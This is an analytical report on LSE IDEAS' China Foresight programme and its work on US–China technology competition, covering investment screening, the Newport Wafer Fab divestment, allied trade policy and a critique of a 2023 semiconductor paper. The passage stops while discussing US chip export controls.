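# LSE IDEAS China Foresight on US–China technology and AI competition

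## What China Foresight is and who writes for it

China Foresight is the China research programme of LSE IDEAS, the foreign policy think tank of the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE). Its researchers study how China's domestic politics shapes its foreign policy, and how that policy affects other regions and industries. They have published little on technology, mainly a 2021 report on how the United States and its allies should compete with China and a 2023 paper on semiconductors, along with a few pieces on related subjects such as space and drones. Yu Jie, a former head of the programme, published her best-known work on US–China technology rivalry after moving to Chatham House, another London foreign policy institute.

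### Origins and aims

The international relations scholar Michael Cox and the historian Arne Westad founded LSE IDEAS in 2008 by enlarging the Cold War Studies Centre, which they had set up at LSE four years earlier. According to Aaron McKeil's *A Short History of IDEAS* (2018), Howard Davies, then the school's director, backed the idea because Britain had no university-based policy institute like Harvard's Kennedy School. London already had Chatham House and the International Institute for Strategic Studies, but neither belonged to a university.

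For several years the two founders held an annual public debate on whether world power was shifting towards Asia. Westad expected the century to centre increasingly on Asia. Cox doubted it because he thought China's future was as uncertain as America's.

China Foresight grew out of the East Asia programme at LSE IDEAS. In 2017, under Yu Jie, it published reports on the Communist Party congress, China's economic reforms since 1978 and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's scheme for building and financing infrastructure abroad. According to McKeil's history of the think tank, Yu also dealt with staff at 10 Downing Street, the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee and the European Union's diplomatic service. McKeil wrote the history for the think tank's tenth anniversary, with a preface by Cox, so it is good evidence that these meetings took place but only weak evidence that they changed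 anyone's mind.

On its programme page, *China Foresight*, LSE IDEAS says the programme aims to understand how Chinese leaders make policy and what Chinese academics and senior officials debate among themselves, and to trace the effects of China's rise across regions and sectors. The programme promises to use this work to provide "policy relevant and actionable advice to strategic circles in the UK and beyond", though LSE IDEAS does not define "strategic circles". In its *Annual Report 2024/25*, LSE IDEAS describes a broader audience, "diverse and international", and adds the aims of informing British discussion of China policy and talking with Chinese researchers and think tanks.

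### Staff and working methods

Chris Alden, a professor of international relations at LSE, directs both LSE IDEAS and its China Foresight programme. Lukas Fiala is head of the programme, Felix Brender is its project associate, and Cox is senior academic adviser to the China Foresight Forum, the programme's wider circle of contributors. These titles come from LSE IDEAS's *Team* page. The programme's contact details still give Fiala's older title, project coordinator, and LSE IDEAS's annual report lists only Fiala, Cox and Brender as the programme's team. Gidon Gautel was project coordinator before Fiala, according to the author notes to an LSE article on think tanks and fake news by Gautel, Keating and colleagues.

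None of the current staff is mainly a technology specialist. In *About Lukas*, Fiala lists his subjects as China's defence industry, its military strategy and its security ties with developing countries. Alden has written mostly about Africa and China's role there. This may be one reason the programme's main technology papers came from outside the core team. LSE IDEAS also runs its AI governance work as a separate project, Digital IR in the Information Age, which Kenddrick Chan heads and Alden advises. Chan and Alden wrote an article on the G7 and AI governance for that project in 2025.

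The programme publishes its longer analysis as research reports, which usually have several authors, and as Strategic Updates, a series of short single-author papers. The 2023 semiconductor paper, a Strategic Update, is fourteen pages long, excluding notes. Most of the recent output is shorter. According to the annual report, between August 2024 and July 2025 the programme ran a three-part seminar series on China and Central Asia, held roundtables, and published 13 articles on its China Dialogues blog, on subjects including critical minerals and China's relations with Russia and Germany. It also sent out more than 30 newsletters with the China-Global South Project, a media organisation that covers China's dealings with developing countries. Each newsletter included a column by the China Foresight team. As part of the continuing partnership, the project has since published a column by Fiala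 and his colleague Saniya Kulkarni on the prospects for China–India relations in 2026.

China Foresight's contact with British officials is harder to measure. LSE IDEAS states in the same annual report that the project "continued to engage policymakers on a range of subjects" but names no department or occasion. Judging by the report, the think tank's strongest link to Whitehall is through another project, Global Strategies, whose head, Peter Jones, hosted private roundtables with the Cabinet Office on future global trends, Israel and Iran, and British energy security.

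### The Forum, and whose views the papers give

The programme launched the China Foresight Forum on 13 July 2020, early in the pandemic. In LSE's announcement (2020), Cox argued that Western discussion of China was becoming polarised between people who thought China could do no wrong and people who blamed it for all the world's troubles. The Forum was to publish papers and hold public events to support a middle ground. Its first paper, by the economist George Magnus, was critical of Beijing. In the LSE IDEAS press release *China wants globalisation but on its own terms*, Magnus said that Xi Jinping sees globalisation as part of a larger design in which "Chinese standards and norms hold sway".

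LSE IDEAS's *China Foresight Forum* page lists 31 members. Sixteen appear only with an outside institution, eleven only with LSE or LSE IDEAS, three with both, and one, Charlotte Lenz, with no affiliation. Those sixteen include three people at Chatham House, journalists from the BBC and the *Financial Times*, and the director of government relations at Rolls-Royce. They also include Nadia Schadlow of the Hudson Institute in Washington, who served as a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration.

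More members work outside LSE than these labels show. Michael Maclay is listed under LSE IDEAS but is executive chairman of a consultancy, Montrose Associates. Lutfey Siddiqi, a visiting professor at LSE IDEAS, has also taught at the National University of Singapore. Lenz worked for the United Nations Development Programme in Moldova while researching for China Foresight, according to the podcast page for Lenz and Alden, *Chinese provinces as foreign policy actors*. Counting these three, at least 22 of the 31 members had a post or affiliation outside LSE. Conversely, Magnus is listed only as an Oxford researcher, although he was also an associate of LSE IDEAS. The list has no date, and some of it is no longer current. It places Leslie Vinjamuri at Chatham House, but she has since become head of the Chicago Council on Global Affairs.

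This mixed circle has no common employer and no obvious common interest, and LSE IDEAS does not ask its members for a common position. Its *About* page lists fostering "a diversity of views and perspectives" among its principles. A China Foresight paper therefore gives the view of the person who signed it. A proposal in the 2021 report is evidence of what its authors thought that January, not of what Cox, Alden or the other Forum members thought, and a difference between that report and the 2023 paper does not mean that one author changed his mind.

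*Protect, Constrain, Contest* (2021), the report on allied technology strategy, had several authors, one of whom, François Chimits, was an analyst at MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin. LSE announced it under the headline *The West needs to respond to China's bid for technology dominance* (2021), which could be mistaken at a glance for the school's own opinion, although the announcement's text attributes the proposals to "academics and China watchers".

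Jonathan Liebenau, an LSE specialist in technology management and a Forum member, wrote *China's Semiconductors* (2023). The back-cover summary, which calls on Britain to combine short-term incentives with a long-term vision, slightly misrepresents his argument. In the body of the paper, he doubts that short-term tax incentives will do much for the longer-term needs he describes, and he warns that short-term, politically reactive policies are likely to waste money.

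### Yu Jie

Yu Jie (Yu is the family name, and LSE also lists her as Jie (Cherry) Yu) moved from China to Britain at 16. She took a first degree at Warwick in 2007 and a master's in international relations at LSE in 2008. She then joined the London office of Roland Berger, a management consultancy, where she advised Chinese state-owned companies that wanted to invest in Europe and European companies that wanted to do better in China. Her LSE doctorate (2010–2014) examined how the Chinese government, the Communist Party and Chinese companies each built relations with the European Union, with climate change as the case study.

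Sources differ on when Yu Jie became head of China Foresight. Chatham House's *Yu Jie* page lists her as "Head of China Foresight" from 2011 to 2018. According to *Jie (Cherry) Yu*, a profile LSE published while she still held the job, she started work at LSE IDEAS in 2011 and "later took over the role" of head. She left LSE in 2018, the year Chatham House gives for the end of her post there. She was still at LSE after March of that year, because in the LSE profile she mentions an article she had placed in the *Financial Times* "earlier this year", when Xi abolished the two-term limit on the Chinese presidency.

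She is now senior research fellow on China in Chatham House's Asia-Pacific Programme and remains an associate fellow of LSE IDEAS. According to Chatham House, she also advises large British companies in the FTSE 100 and major financial institutions on China. That work is relevant to her writing on the cost of separating the US and Chinese economies.

She has changed employers but kept much the same method. In the LSE profile, she objected to treating China as one huge actor. She argued that companies and public institutions inside the country pursue their own economic interests, and that those interests influence its diplomacy. China Foresight still describes its approach as working "from the inside out". However, the work she has published since 2018 as a Chatham House fellow belongs to her and Chatham House, even though the Forum lists her.

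### What the programme has published

LSE IDEAS's *Publications* page for the programme lists 13 items, dated from June 2012 to April 2022. One, the 2021 report, is mainly about technology competition. Three others cover the risks of US–China rivalry in space, exports of Chinese armed drones along the Belt and Road, and Chinese diplomats' use of Twitter. The remaining nine cover the Belt and Road, Africa, Serbia, the Party congress and China's economic strategy. Chips, export controls, technical standards and AI do not appear in any title or summary on the page. The page omits the 2023 semiconductor paper, which would be only the second item mainly about technology competition.

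### Terms from trade policy and chipmaking

Five ideas recur in the technology papers and in Yu Jie's writing.

Export controls forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or require a licence for it. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts how the US government used them to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chips, chip design software and chipmaking equipment, which kept it out of the market for 5G phones until 2023. In October 2022 the government imposed controls on China as a whole, restricting sales of the chips used to train advanced AI models. An analyst interviewed by The Wire China called this a paradigm shift.

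In investment screening, a government reviews foreign purchases of companies or assets on national security grounds. British ministers allowed the Chinese firm Wingtech to buy Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in south Wales, in 2021, then ordered it to sell a majority stake in 2022. Liebenau sees the reversal as a sign of British ambivalence about Chinese investment.

Decoupling is the separation of two economies' trade, investment and technology, whether governments intend it or it results gradually from companies' decisions. Either side can contribute to it. Asialink's *China is winning Trump's trade war* describes a Chinese government that does not want to decouple but believes Washington is determined to. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* describes Beijing's own campaign to replace foreign technology, with Huawei in the lead.

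Technical standards are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together, such as one company's phone and another's network. Firms compete to shape these standards because a company can charge rivals for using its patented methods if a standard includes them. Western and Japanese firms long dominated standard-setting, and Liebenau argues that Chinese firms gained influence in the international standards bodies when American-led pressure reduced those bodies' role.

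Chip designers work out a chip's circuits, largely in software, and manufacturers form those circuits on silicon in factories that cost billions of dollars. Separate companies often do the two jobs. Nvidia, for example, designs its AI processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. The factories' machines come from other firms, and the Netherlands has a virtual monopoly on the most critical equipment, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. A country can therefore lead the world in chip design and still depend on foreign companies to make its chips.

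## The 2021 plan for allied technology competition with China

China Foresight published *Protect, Constrain, Contest* on 27 January 2021, a week after Joe Biden became US president. Its six authors were Peter Watkins, Chimits, Ashley Lenihan, Stephen Paduano, Anthony Vinci and Liebenau. Two had worked in government security, Watkins as a director general at the British Ministry of Defence until 2018 and Vinci as chief technology officer of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In February and March 2021 the authors summarised their arguments in a series of posts on the LSE Business Review blog.

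Watkins (2021), in *A three-pillar strategic framework for competing with China*, placed China between a military challenge like Russia and an ordinary economic competitor, for three linked reasons. China's economy is very large and growing fast, which he did not think unmanageable by itself. Beijing also follows international rules selectively: it limits access to its own market while its companies sell freely abroad, subsidises chosen industries, and sponsors industrial espionage. Finally, Watkins attributed this behaviour more to the Communist Party's political agenda, which he called irreconcilable with Western liberal values, than to any wish to protect Chinese industry.

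Much of the plan depends on that last claim. Governments can bargain with a protectionist trading partner by offering access to their own markets in return for access to its market. But if the Party's aims are political, a trade deal would not address the cause, and Western governments have a reason to treat company takeovers and equipment sales as security matters. Watkins admitted that this would be in tension with a free-market approach. His post contains little evidence about motive beyond Beijing's handling of the first Covid outbreak and its conduct towards Australia and Hong Kong. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Yu Jie's view that Chinese companies and public institutions pursue interests of their own.

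### Protect: export controls and investment screening

The first of the plan's three pillars, Protect, concerns technologies in which Western companies are still ahead. China can acquire these technologies by buying the goods, directly or through a third country, or by investing in the companies that make them. Watkins wanted governments to tighten export controls and investment screening, make both more adaptable, and look for gaps between countries' rules. Allies have to close those gaps together, because a British ban on selling a machine achieves little if a company elsewhere in Europe is allowed to sell a similar one.

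Watkins named Chimits, Lenihan and Vinci as the contributors on this pillar. Chimits, a former deputy head of trade policy at the French economy ministry, wrote about transatlantic cooperation again that October, nine months after the report, in MERICS's *Chasing the ghost of transatlantic cooperation to level the playing field*. He found that the EU had built up its tools against Chinese distortions of competition, but that tough action and costly Chinese retaliation were still to come. The Biden administration had dropped Donald Trump's more controversial rhetoric and kept the vast majority of his economic measures, but it had not yet settled on the clear approach that the plan needed.

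Lenihan (2021) made the most detailed proposals on investment. *Foreign investment regimes* set three conditions for a screening system that works across the alliance: consistent rules, open communication between allies, and institutions with the capacity to screen investments.

She wanted every ally to have an investment-screening law that follows the guidelines of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. The law should state which deals it covers and how officials review them, so that it catches dangerous purchases without deterring harmless investors. Each government would make its own decisions within a decentralised system, rather than hand them to a joint authority. The system would cover NATO and the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Her model was the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States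 (CFIUS), in which several agencies review deals together. Just over half of EU member states had a screening regime, and these regimes differed widely.

Governments were already expanding investment screening. *Expanding the Transatlantic Toolbox for Economic and Strategic Competition with China* (Lovely, 2021) described a "confluence of policy reforms" in which a 2018 American law widened the range of investments subject to review and the EU adopted a common screening framework in 2019.

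Communication between allies matters because buyers have become better at hiding their identities. They often buy through companies set up for the deal, which makes the real owner hard to trace, but an ally's intelligence service may know who it is. A government may also want to block a foreign deal that threatens its own security, and it can rarely enforce that decision without the other country's help. Lenihan therefore wanted experienced contacts in each state and suggested that review bodies exchange staff.

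She used "capacity" to mean people with the right training and security clearances, good databases, and enough money. Agencies that have these and draw on several departments can also better resist political pressure. She expected Britain's new regime to struggle here because it would have a large caseload across many sectors.

Lenihan also warned that reviewers should consider only national security, not the broader national interest or other protectionist motives. Governments that mix these with security confuse investors and weaken their own case that a security review can be legitimate.

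### Newport Wafer Fab

The British bill that Lenihan discussed became the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers examine an acquisition, attach conditions to it, block it, or order the buyer to sell. The Act came into force on 4 January 2022, but ministers can apply it to deals completed since 12 November 2020. The sale of Newport Wafer Fab, the Welsh chip factory, took place between those dates.

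The buyer was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech. Nexperia was already a customer of the factory and had become its second-largest shareholder in 2019, according to Semiconductor Today's *Vishay completes acquisition of Nexperia’s Newport Wafer Fab following UK Government approval* (2024). It bought the remaining 86% of the shares on 5 July 2021. Nexperia (2022) maintained that the business department and the National Security Adviser had each reviewed the purchase and found no substantive concern that justified blocking it.

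In April 2022 members of the US Congress called on the president to put diplomatic pressure on Britain over the deal, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Reflections on the UK Government’s Decision to Unwind Nexperia’s Acquisition*. On 25 May the business secretary called the deal in for a national security assessment. On 16 November 2022 a later business secretary used section 26 of the Act to order Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company, which would return it to its earlier minority stake. This was the first time the government had used its retrospective powers to undo a completed corporate acquisition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022).

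The department gave two reasons in a one-page notice, *Publication of notice of Final Order* (BEIS, 2022). The first was that Newport might return to making compound semiconductors, chips that combine elements such as gallium and nitrogen instead of using silicon alone, and that the resulting know-how might undermine British capabilities. The second was that the factory's location could give its owner access to expertise in the cluster of chip firms in south Wales, and that the factory's links with the cluster might shut those firms out of future work relevant to national security. Neither reason refers to the chips the factory was making at the time.

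Nexperia had offered to stay out of compound semiconductors at Newport and to give the government a direct role in managing the factory. It complained that ministers never discussed the offer. A year later it agreed to sell the factory to Vishay, an American company, for $177 million, though Nexperia (2023) said it would keep contesting the order. Ministers approved the new sale on 1 March 2024, on condition that Vishay inform them before selling, leasing or licensing any part of the site. The sale closed within days, 32 months after Nexperia's purchase.

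The record is mixed by Lenihan's standard of consistent rules. Parliament had passed the Act before Nexperia bought the shares, so the company could have known that ministers would have this power. But it could hardly have predicted how they would use it after two reviews had gone in its favour. According to Hansard (2022), Lord Fox asked in the House of Lords whether the government had changed its view of the factory or its view of China. The minister, Lord Callanan, denied that policy had changed.

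Callanan kept to Lenihan's distinction between security and national interest, at least in public. When peers brought up electric cars, the trade deficit with China and the general shortage of chips, he repeated that ministers had decided on national security grounds alone and that industrial policy had played no part. Outsiders cannot check this because the full assessment is secret. A phrase like "undermine UK capabilities" could cover commercial as well as military harm.

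It is harder to judge how well allies communicated. The appeal from Congress came shortly before the call-in, but the timing does not prove that the appeal caused it. Neither government has published an account of any intelligence they shared. There was also little to uncover, because Nexperia's Chinese ownership was public knowledge.

A later case is a better test of Lenihan's point about hidden buyers. In November 2024 ministers ordered a Chinese-owned company, FTDI Holding, to give up its stake in Future Technology Devices International, a Scottish chip designer. According to Clifford Chance's *UK High Court upholds NSIA order to divest on national security grounds* (2025), officials were already watching the deal when they learned on 23 May 2023, from correspondence with the chip designer, that majority control had gone to a different buyer than they had thought. They called the deal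 in for review almost exactly six months later, close to the legal deadline. The court upheld the order in 2025, although the buyer won on one of its grounds of appeal. The decisive information came from the chip designer, and there is no public sign that an ally supplied it.

Britain has built the capacity to screen investments, though the load is heavy. Callanan told the Lords that the screening unit had received 222 notifications and called in 17 deals by its first report in March 2022. In 2024/25 it received more than 1,100 notifications. CFIUS, its American counterpart, received 325 filings in 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK High Court rejects second challenge under UK investment screening regime*. The gap in workload is smaller than the gap in filings, because Britain makes notification compulsory in many sectors and examined only about 5% of its cases in depth.

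### Constrain: trade rules and mutual aid

The second pillar, Constrain, is meant to stop China from tilting international rules in its favour. Watkins wanted allies to strengthen the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the bodies that set technical standards. He assigned the topic of the WTO's current problems and their remedies to Paduano, who headed LSE's Economic Diplomacy Commission.

The largest of those problems originated in Washington. Governments that lose a trade dispute at the WTO can take it to an appellate body, but the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 too few had remained to hear a case. Chatham House's interview *Lessons from Trump's assault on the World Trade Organization* (2021) attributes this to a long list of procedural complaints and a wider American concern that the WTO had failed to deal with China's trading practices.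 The EU responded with a substitute appeals procedure open to any WTO member, which more than 50 states had agreed to join by July 2021. The procedure binds only those that join, so the allies could not use it to hold the United States to a ruling. Liebenau's observation that American pressure had left room for Chinese firms in standards bodies points to much the same weakness.

LSE IDEAS returned to WTO reform in *Reflections on WTO Reform* (Garcia Bercero, 2025), a set of four lectures by a former European Commission trade official. He added a postscript after Trump won re-election on what the paper calls a "disruptive trade policy agenda". WTO members have continued to discuss reform since then, but *Reform of the World Trade Organization*, an article in LSE's public policy journal, lists "a destructive US" and a rising China among the obstacles.

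In *Economic defence alliances may help deter economic warfare*, Vinci (2021) doubted that existing institutions could help at all against economic coercion, the use of trade to punish another government for its policies. His main example was the tariffs and other restrictions that China put on Australian beef, barley and wine after Australia called for an investigation into the origins of Covid-19. As with a military threat, the attacker makes a policy more harmful to the victim until the victim would rather give in. In his view, the WTO, NATO and the United Nations had neither the mandate nor the tools to respond, and they had given no support to any country under such pressure.

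Vinci proposed an economic alliance modelled on NATO. Members would agree in advance what counts as an economic attack and help any member that suffered one. They could impose counter-tariffs, lend the victim money as the International Monetary Fund does, buy the goods it could no longer sell, and release reserves of materials such as rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics. They could also apply joint rules to hostile investment. Vinci hoped the promise of help would deter most attacks.

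By Vinci's own example, the counter-measures he recommended could lead to war. He warned that economic conflict can do so and cited the American trade restrictions on Japan before Pearl Harbor, which were a response to Japanese aggression. Australia also withstood Chinese economic coercion without an alliance. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *How China’s silent coercion has Europe sanctioning itself* gives the conventional reading, that the damage to trade was sharp but short-lived.

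*The Case for an Economic NATO* (2022) records that interest in the idea grew after Russia invaded Ukraine and China put pressure on Lithuania. The EU has since adopted something close to it for its own members, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the bloc retaliate when a foreign government uses trade to force a change of policy. But in *More trade-defense tools might not solve the EU’s China problem*, Pandiello (2026) described the instrument as little used and suggested that new tools might only expose the EU's hesitation. A deterrent needs members willing to accept the losses that come with using it, and Vinci's post has little on how to persuade them.

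### Contest: dependence on Huawei, and Liebenau's doubts

The third pillar, Contest, concerns technologies in which China has taken the lead or might take it. Watkins's example was Huawei's equipment for 5G mobile networks. An operator that builds its network with one company's equipment depends on that company for repairs and software updates, and pays heavily to switch. In July 2020 British ministers told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, giving them more than seven years to do it.

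Watkins wanted governments to reduce this kind of dependence, prevent it in later technologies such as AI, and regain the lead in fields such as clean energy. Countries that relied less on Chinese suppliers would be harder to coerce, and the West would have more to offer the states that both sides were courting. He does not explain in his post what dependence in AI would involve or how governments should prevent it. Christopher Coker, then a director of LSE IDEAS, said in LSE's announcement of the report that two separate technological and online systems were emerging and might shape the future of AI.

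Liebenau made the specific proposals in *How the West can respond to China's technology surge* (2021). He recommended that Western countries finance technology over longer periods, tolerate failed experiments, and use large public projects in transport and information infrastructure to create work for technology firms. He named two London institutes as possible models: the Crick, which does biomedical research, and the Turing, which does research on data science and AI.

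He was much less hopeful about restrictions. He wrote that Huawei had taken the technical lead in 5G more than ten years earlier, and that Western countries could not expect to regain dominance with short-term policies that "constrain trade, re-design standards or invoke specious security restrictions". Yet tighter controls are the core of the Protect pillar in the same report.

The two positions are partly compatible. Protect applies to technologies in which the West is ahead, while Liebenau was writing about how to recover a lead already lost. His word "specious" also allows for restrictions with a real security purpose, the distinction Lenihan wanted governments to observe. But Watkins and Liebenau disagree about causes. Watkins put industrial espionage and subsidies near the centre of the problem. Liebenau agreed that theft was common but thought it had added relatively little to Chinese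 companies' growth, compared with finance, education and government purchasing. If he is right, even well-run controls would address only a minor cause of China's rise. They might still keep a particular machine or design out of military use, which is a narrower aim than keeping technological leadership.

### A willing partner in Washington

All three pillars depend on the United States wanting to work with its allies. Under Biden it often did, usually on its own terms. Washington introduced chip controls in October 2022, and a few months later Japan and the Netherlands agreed to align with them. Duchâtel (2023), in *Europe in the New World of Export Controls*, noted that the three governments had not published the details and that the agreement drew sharp criticism in parts of Europe. This was the kind of coordination Protect requires, though the allies were adapting to an American decision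 more than making a joint one.

Some of the common ground survived the change of president. *Staying focused* (Bartsch, Fix and colleagues, 2025) observed at the start of Trump's second term that the United States and the EU both saw China as a political, economic and technological challenge. In one chapter, Chimits and Jacob Gunter called transatlantic coordination key to dealing with China's flood of exports. This agreement did not produce a joint policy, and in 2025 the Trump administration put new tariffs on allies as well as on China. By Vinci's definition, a tariff meant to force another government to change its policy is coercion whoever imposes it, but the alliance he proposed had no provision for coercion by its strongest likely member.

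The dispute over rare earths that year was the clearest test. China extended its export controls to a wide range of technologies for mining, processing and recycling them. According to *Beijing hold'em*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, American trade and technology policy had provoked the escalation, and American counter-measures then brought about a truce. Some European companies benefited, but the EU had no part in negotiating the truce or its extension. Europe's defence industry still relied on China for almost all its rare-earth products. Vinci had proposed shared reserves and mutual aid for this sort of emergency, but the allies had neither in place.

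Allied controls would have been difficult even with a more cooperative president. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) draws lessons from CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Conditions then were unusually favourable, yet members mistrusted one another and broke the rules. Washington's attempts to enforce its controls on allied companies also caused political crises. China is better than the Soviet Union was at obtaining forbidden technology and building on it.

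The idea of an economic alliance still has advocates in Washington. *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 6*, published in July 2026 by the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls for the United States to lead binding agreements with allies that would strengthen their strategic industries and weaken China's. This aim is more openly offensive than anything in Watkins's summary. For now, the parts of the 2021 plan that have fared best are those a government can carry out alone. Britain did not need American consent to pass its screening law or order the sale of the Newport factory, but restoring the WTO's appellate body requires it. An economic alliance without the United States would also have far less power to deter Beijing.

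## The argument about semiconductors, export controls and AI

In *China's Semiconductors*, his November 2023 paper, Liebenau explains how China became a large chip producer and why he expected American policy to disappoint. His history of China's rise, his remarks on standards and machine learning, and nearly all his recommendations repeat, often word for word, what he published in 2021 as part of the plan for allied competition with China. He wrote in both texts that Huawei took the lead in 5G "over ten years ago", although the texts appeared nearly three years apart. The new material is about chips, covering how production moved to China, how Chinese firms responded to American threats, and what Western governments were spending.

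### From offshoring to self-reliance

Liebenau writes that advanced chip design and the machinery for making the best chips need the most planning and investment, while firms can run the rest of the business much like any other commodity trade. He says American and European companies dominated design and equipment for about two decades, while mainly Chinese factories supplied mass-produced commodity chips.

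He credits China's growth to three advantages: a nationwide programme of engineering education and research, plentiful cheap capital, and a fast-growing home market for digital goods. Foreign investors such as Sony, Samsung and Hyundai also helped by giving Chinese firms working examples of how to assemble products efficiently and absorb technology. State banks and city governments provided the capital. Chengdu, for example, covered most of the cost of a new plant for Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chipmaker.

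Western companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm, by contrast, shed their less profitable manufacturing in the United States and kept the skilled work. Each followed its own commercial interest, but together they split the industry into large-scale production in China and high-value design in a few other countries.

Liebenau thought this division could have lasted into the 2030s. He blamed its early breakdown on the ambitions of a few Chinese manufacturers, especially Huawei, and on Washington's export restrictions and threats of trade war, which began midway through Donald Trump's first term. He accepted that controls on advanced military technology can hold back a hostile power, but only until that power can copy the technology and improve on it. China already had the engineers to attempt this, so the threat of being cut off led Huawei to move faster than it otherwise would have, and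 Beijing pressed chipmakers to take more finance and expand. He concluded that by 2023 the American goals of holding China back and building capacity at home were "all being frustrated".

### Huawei's chips and other doubtful figures

Huawei is his main evidence for this acceleration. He writes that in the mid-2010s the company produced about 5% of the chips it needed and bought the rest from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and others. By around 2019, he writes, its "in-house chip manufacturing capacity" covered 30% or more. He gives no source for either figure.

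The claim that Huawei could make a third of its own chips is wrong as a statement about manufacturing. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips, and TSMC made the advanced ones. When the US government barred Huawei in 2020 from using manufacturers that relied on American technology, TSMC had to stop making Huawei's Ascend AI processors, and Huawei turned to SMIC. Huawei also lost the 5G phone market until 2023, which would have been unlikely if it could have made that many chips itself.

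The figures are more plausible as the share of chips that Huawei designed for itself, but then the dates don't fit Liebenau's explanation well. Washington put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts American sales to named companies, only in May 2019. The threats he blames began somewhat earlier, but a new chip takes years to develop, and HiSilicon had been designing phone processors since long before the threats. A rise from 5% to 30% by 2019 would mostly reflect a strategy Huawei had already chosen.

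Liebenau also says TSMC produces its chips "largely in China". TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and its plants in Shanghai and Nanjing use older processes. The error matters to his argument because American controls depend on Washington's ability to stop TSMC from serving Chinese customers, which would be far harder if most of its factories were on the mainland.

He reports that 63.6% of Qualcomm's sales by value are in China. Qualcomm's accounts generally assign chip revenue to the country where its customers build their devices, so a processor delivered to a factory in China counts as Chinese revenue even if the finished phone is sold in Germany. The percentage shows how exposed Qualcomm is to a halt in trade, but it overstates how much Chinese consumers buy.

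His picture of mainly Chinese supply also needs qualifying, because China was never close to being the main maker of chips in general. In *The Power of Innovation*, a study for CSIS, Kennedy (2026) puts SMIC's share of the contract chipmaking market at 6% in mid-2025, against about 70% for TSMC. Those are shares of revenue, which understate output of cheap chips, and Kennedy agrees that SMIC and its smaller rival Hua Hong have gained substantially in older designs.

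### What public money can buy

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 committed $52.7 billion to semiconductors. Liebenau argues that the money would take effect slowly. IMEC, a Belgian research centre for microelectronics, runs on less than $1 billion a year, so the Act's budget would fund it for more than half a century. He infers that the sum is too large to spend quickly on research. If the government spent all of it on advanced factories, it could pay for about half a dozen at roughly $9 billion each, and would wait several years for their output.

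Neither comparison fits the Act well. Congress set aside $39 billion of the total for manufacturing incentives, so research was not the main use. The estimate of six factories assumes that the government pays their full cost, but subsidized companies also invest their own money. Liebenau himself mentions about $300 billion of expected private investment.

His point about skilled workers is stronger. A country that wants more chip engineers must first interest teenagers in the right subjects, and he expects this to take a decade even if universities and employers start at once. He adds that education systems in Britain and most other European countries have little spare capacity for it.

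Kennedy cites an industry estimate that Beijing's semiconductor policies cost $142 billion between 2014 and 2023, nearly three times as much as the CHIPS Act. He advises Washington not to try to win a spending race. The second Trump administration has in any case abandoned the patient commitment that Liebenau wanted. It has retreated from most industrial policy that needs federal money and relies on tariffs and on pressing foreign companies to invest.

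He estimates that Britain's plans came to around 5% of American incentives. He does not specify whether he means the CHIPS Act's chip funding, which would put Britain's plans at about $2.6 billion, or the $280 billion of new federal spending he cites elsewhere, which would put them at $14 billion. The British semiconductor strategy of May 2023, which he does not discuss, promised up to £1 billion over ten years, about half of the lower figure.

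In 2021 he had recommended long-term finance, tolerance of failure and public projects. In the chip paper he adds a goal, that each leading economy should be able to make high-technology goods at home and keep some capability of its own in advanced chip design and production. He does not choose which parts of the industry Britain should keep, or estimate the cost. Better education and long-term finance would address two of China's three advantages. Only the public projects address the third, a huge home market, and a medium-sized country cannot build enough of them to match it.

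Western governments should be selective about what they learn from China. Kennedy finds real progress there alongside waste, mounting debt and many failures, and some of the successes came despite the planners. The carmaker Geely, for instance, defied central government rules against newcomers when it entered the industry. Liebenau is right that companies learn from failed experiments, but a government that finances such experiments also needs a way to stop paying for the hopeless ones.

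### How American pressure affected technical standards

Liebenau gives no example in either version of how American pressure on multilateral bodies helped Chinese firms in standard-setting. Kennedy's evidence supports part of the claim, though the damage he describes came mostly from an attempt to exclude Huawei.

After the US government put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, American companies risked breaking export law by sharing sensitive, non-public information with the company in standards meetings. Some participated less, so they made fewer proposals and had less influence. The Wi-Fi Alliance and the Bluetooth industry group suspended Huawei's membership, then reversed the decision within days after complaints from all sides. The government issued clearer guidance only in 2022 and 2024. By then Huawei, which feared that exclusion would put its products 6 to 18 months behind, had begun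 developing NearLink, a possible replacement for Bluetooth.

But China's influence was already growing before any of this. Between 2009 and 2012, when engineers were developing the 4G standards, Huawei contributed the second-most proposals, behind Sweden's Ericsson. The number of Chinese organisations in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, rose from 14 in 2008 to 139 in 2025, while the number of American ones fell from 148 to 119. Kennedy mostly credits the growing technical skill of Chinese companies. He also finds no case in which China has dominated an entire international standard to the detriment of Western firms. American policy probably added to a rise that would have happened anyway.

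### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The body of Liebenau's paper deals mainly with the restrictions from Trump's first term. It barely touches on the October 2022 controls, although they were a year old when the paper came out. Those controls targeted all of China instead of selected companies, and covered chipmaking machines as well as chips. They also applied to foreign suppliers that use American technology, including the equipment makers ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

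The Biden administration closed gaps in its export controls in late 2023 and late 2024. According to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, the first revision covered two more Nvidia chips, the A800 and H800, and extended licensing requirements to another 43 countries to prevent China from obtaining chips through them.

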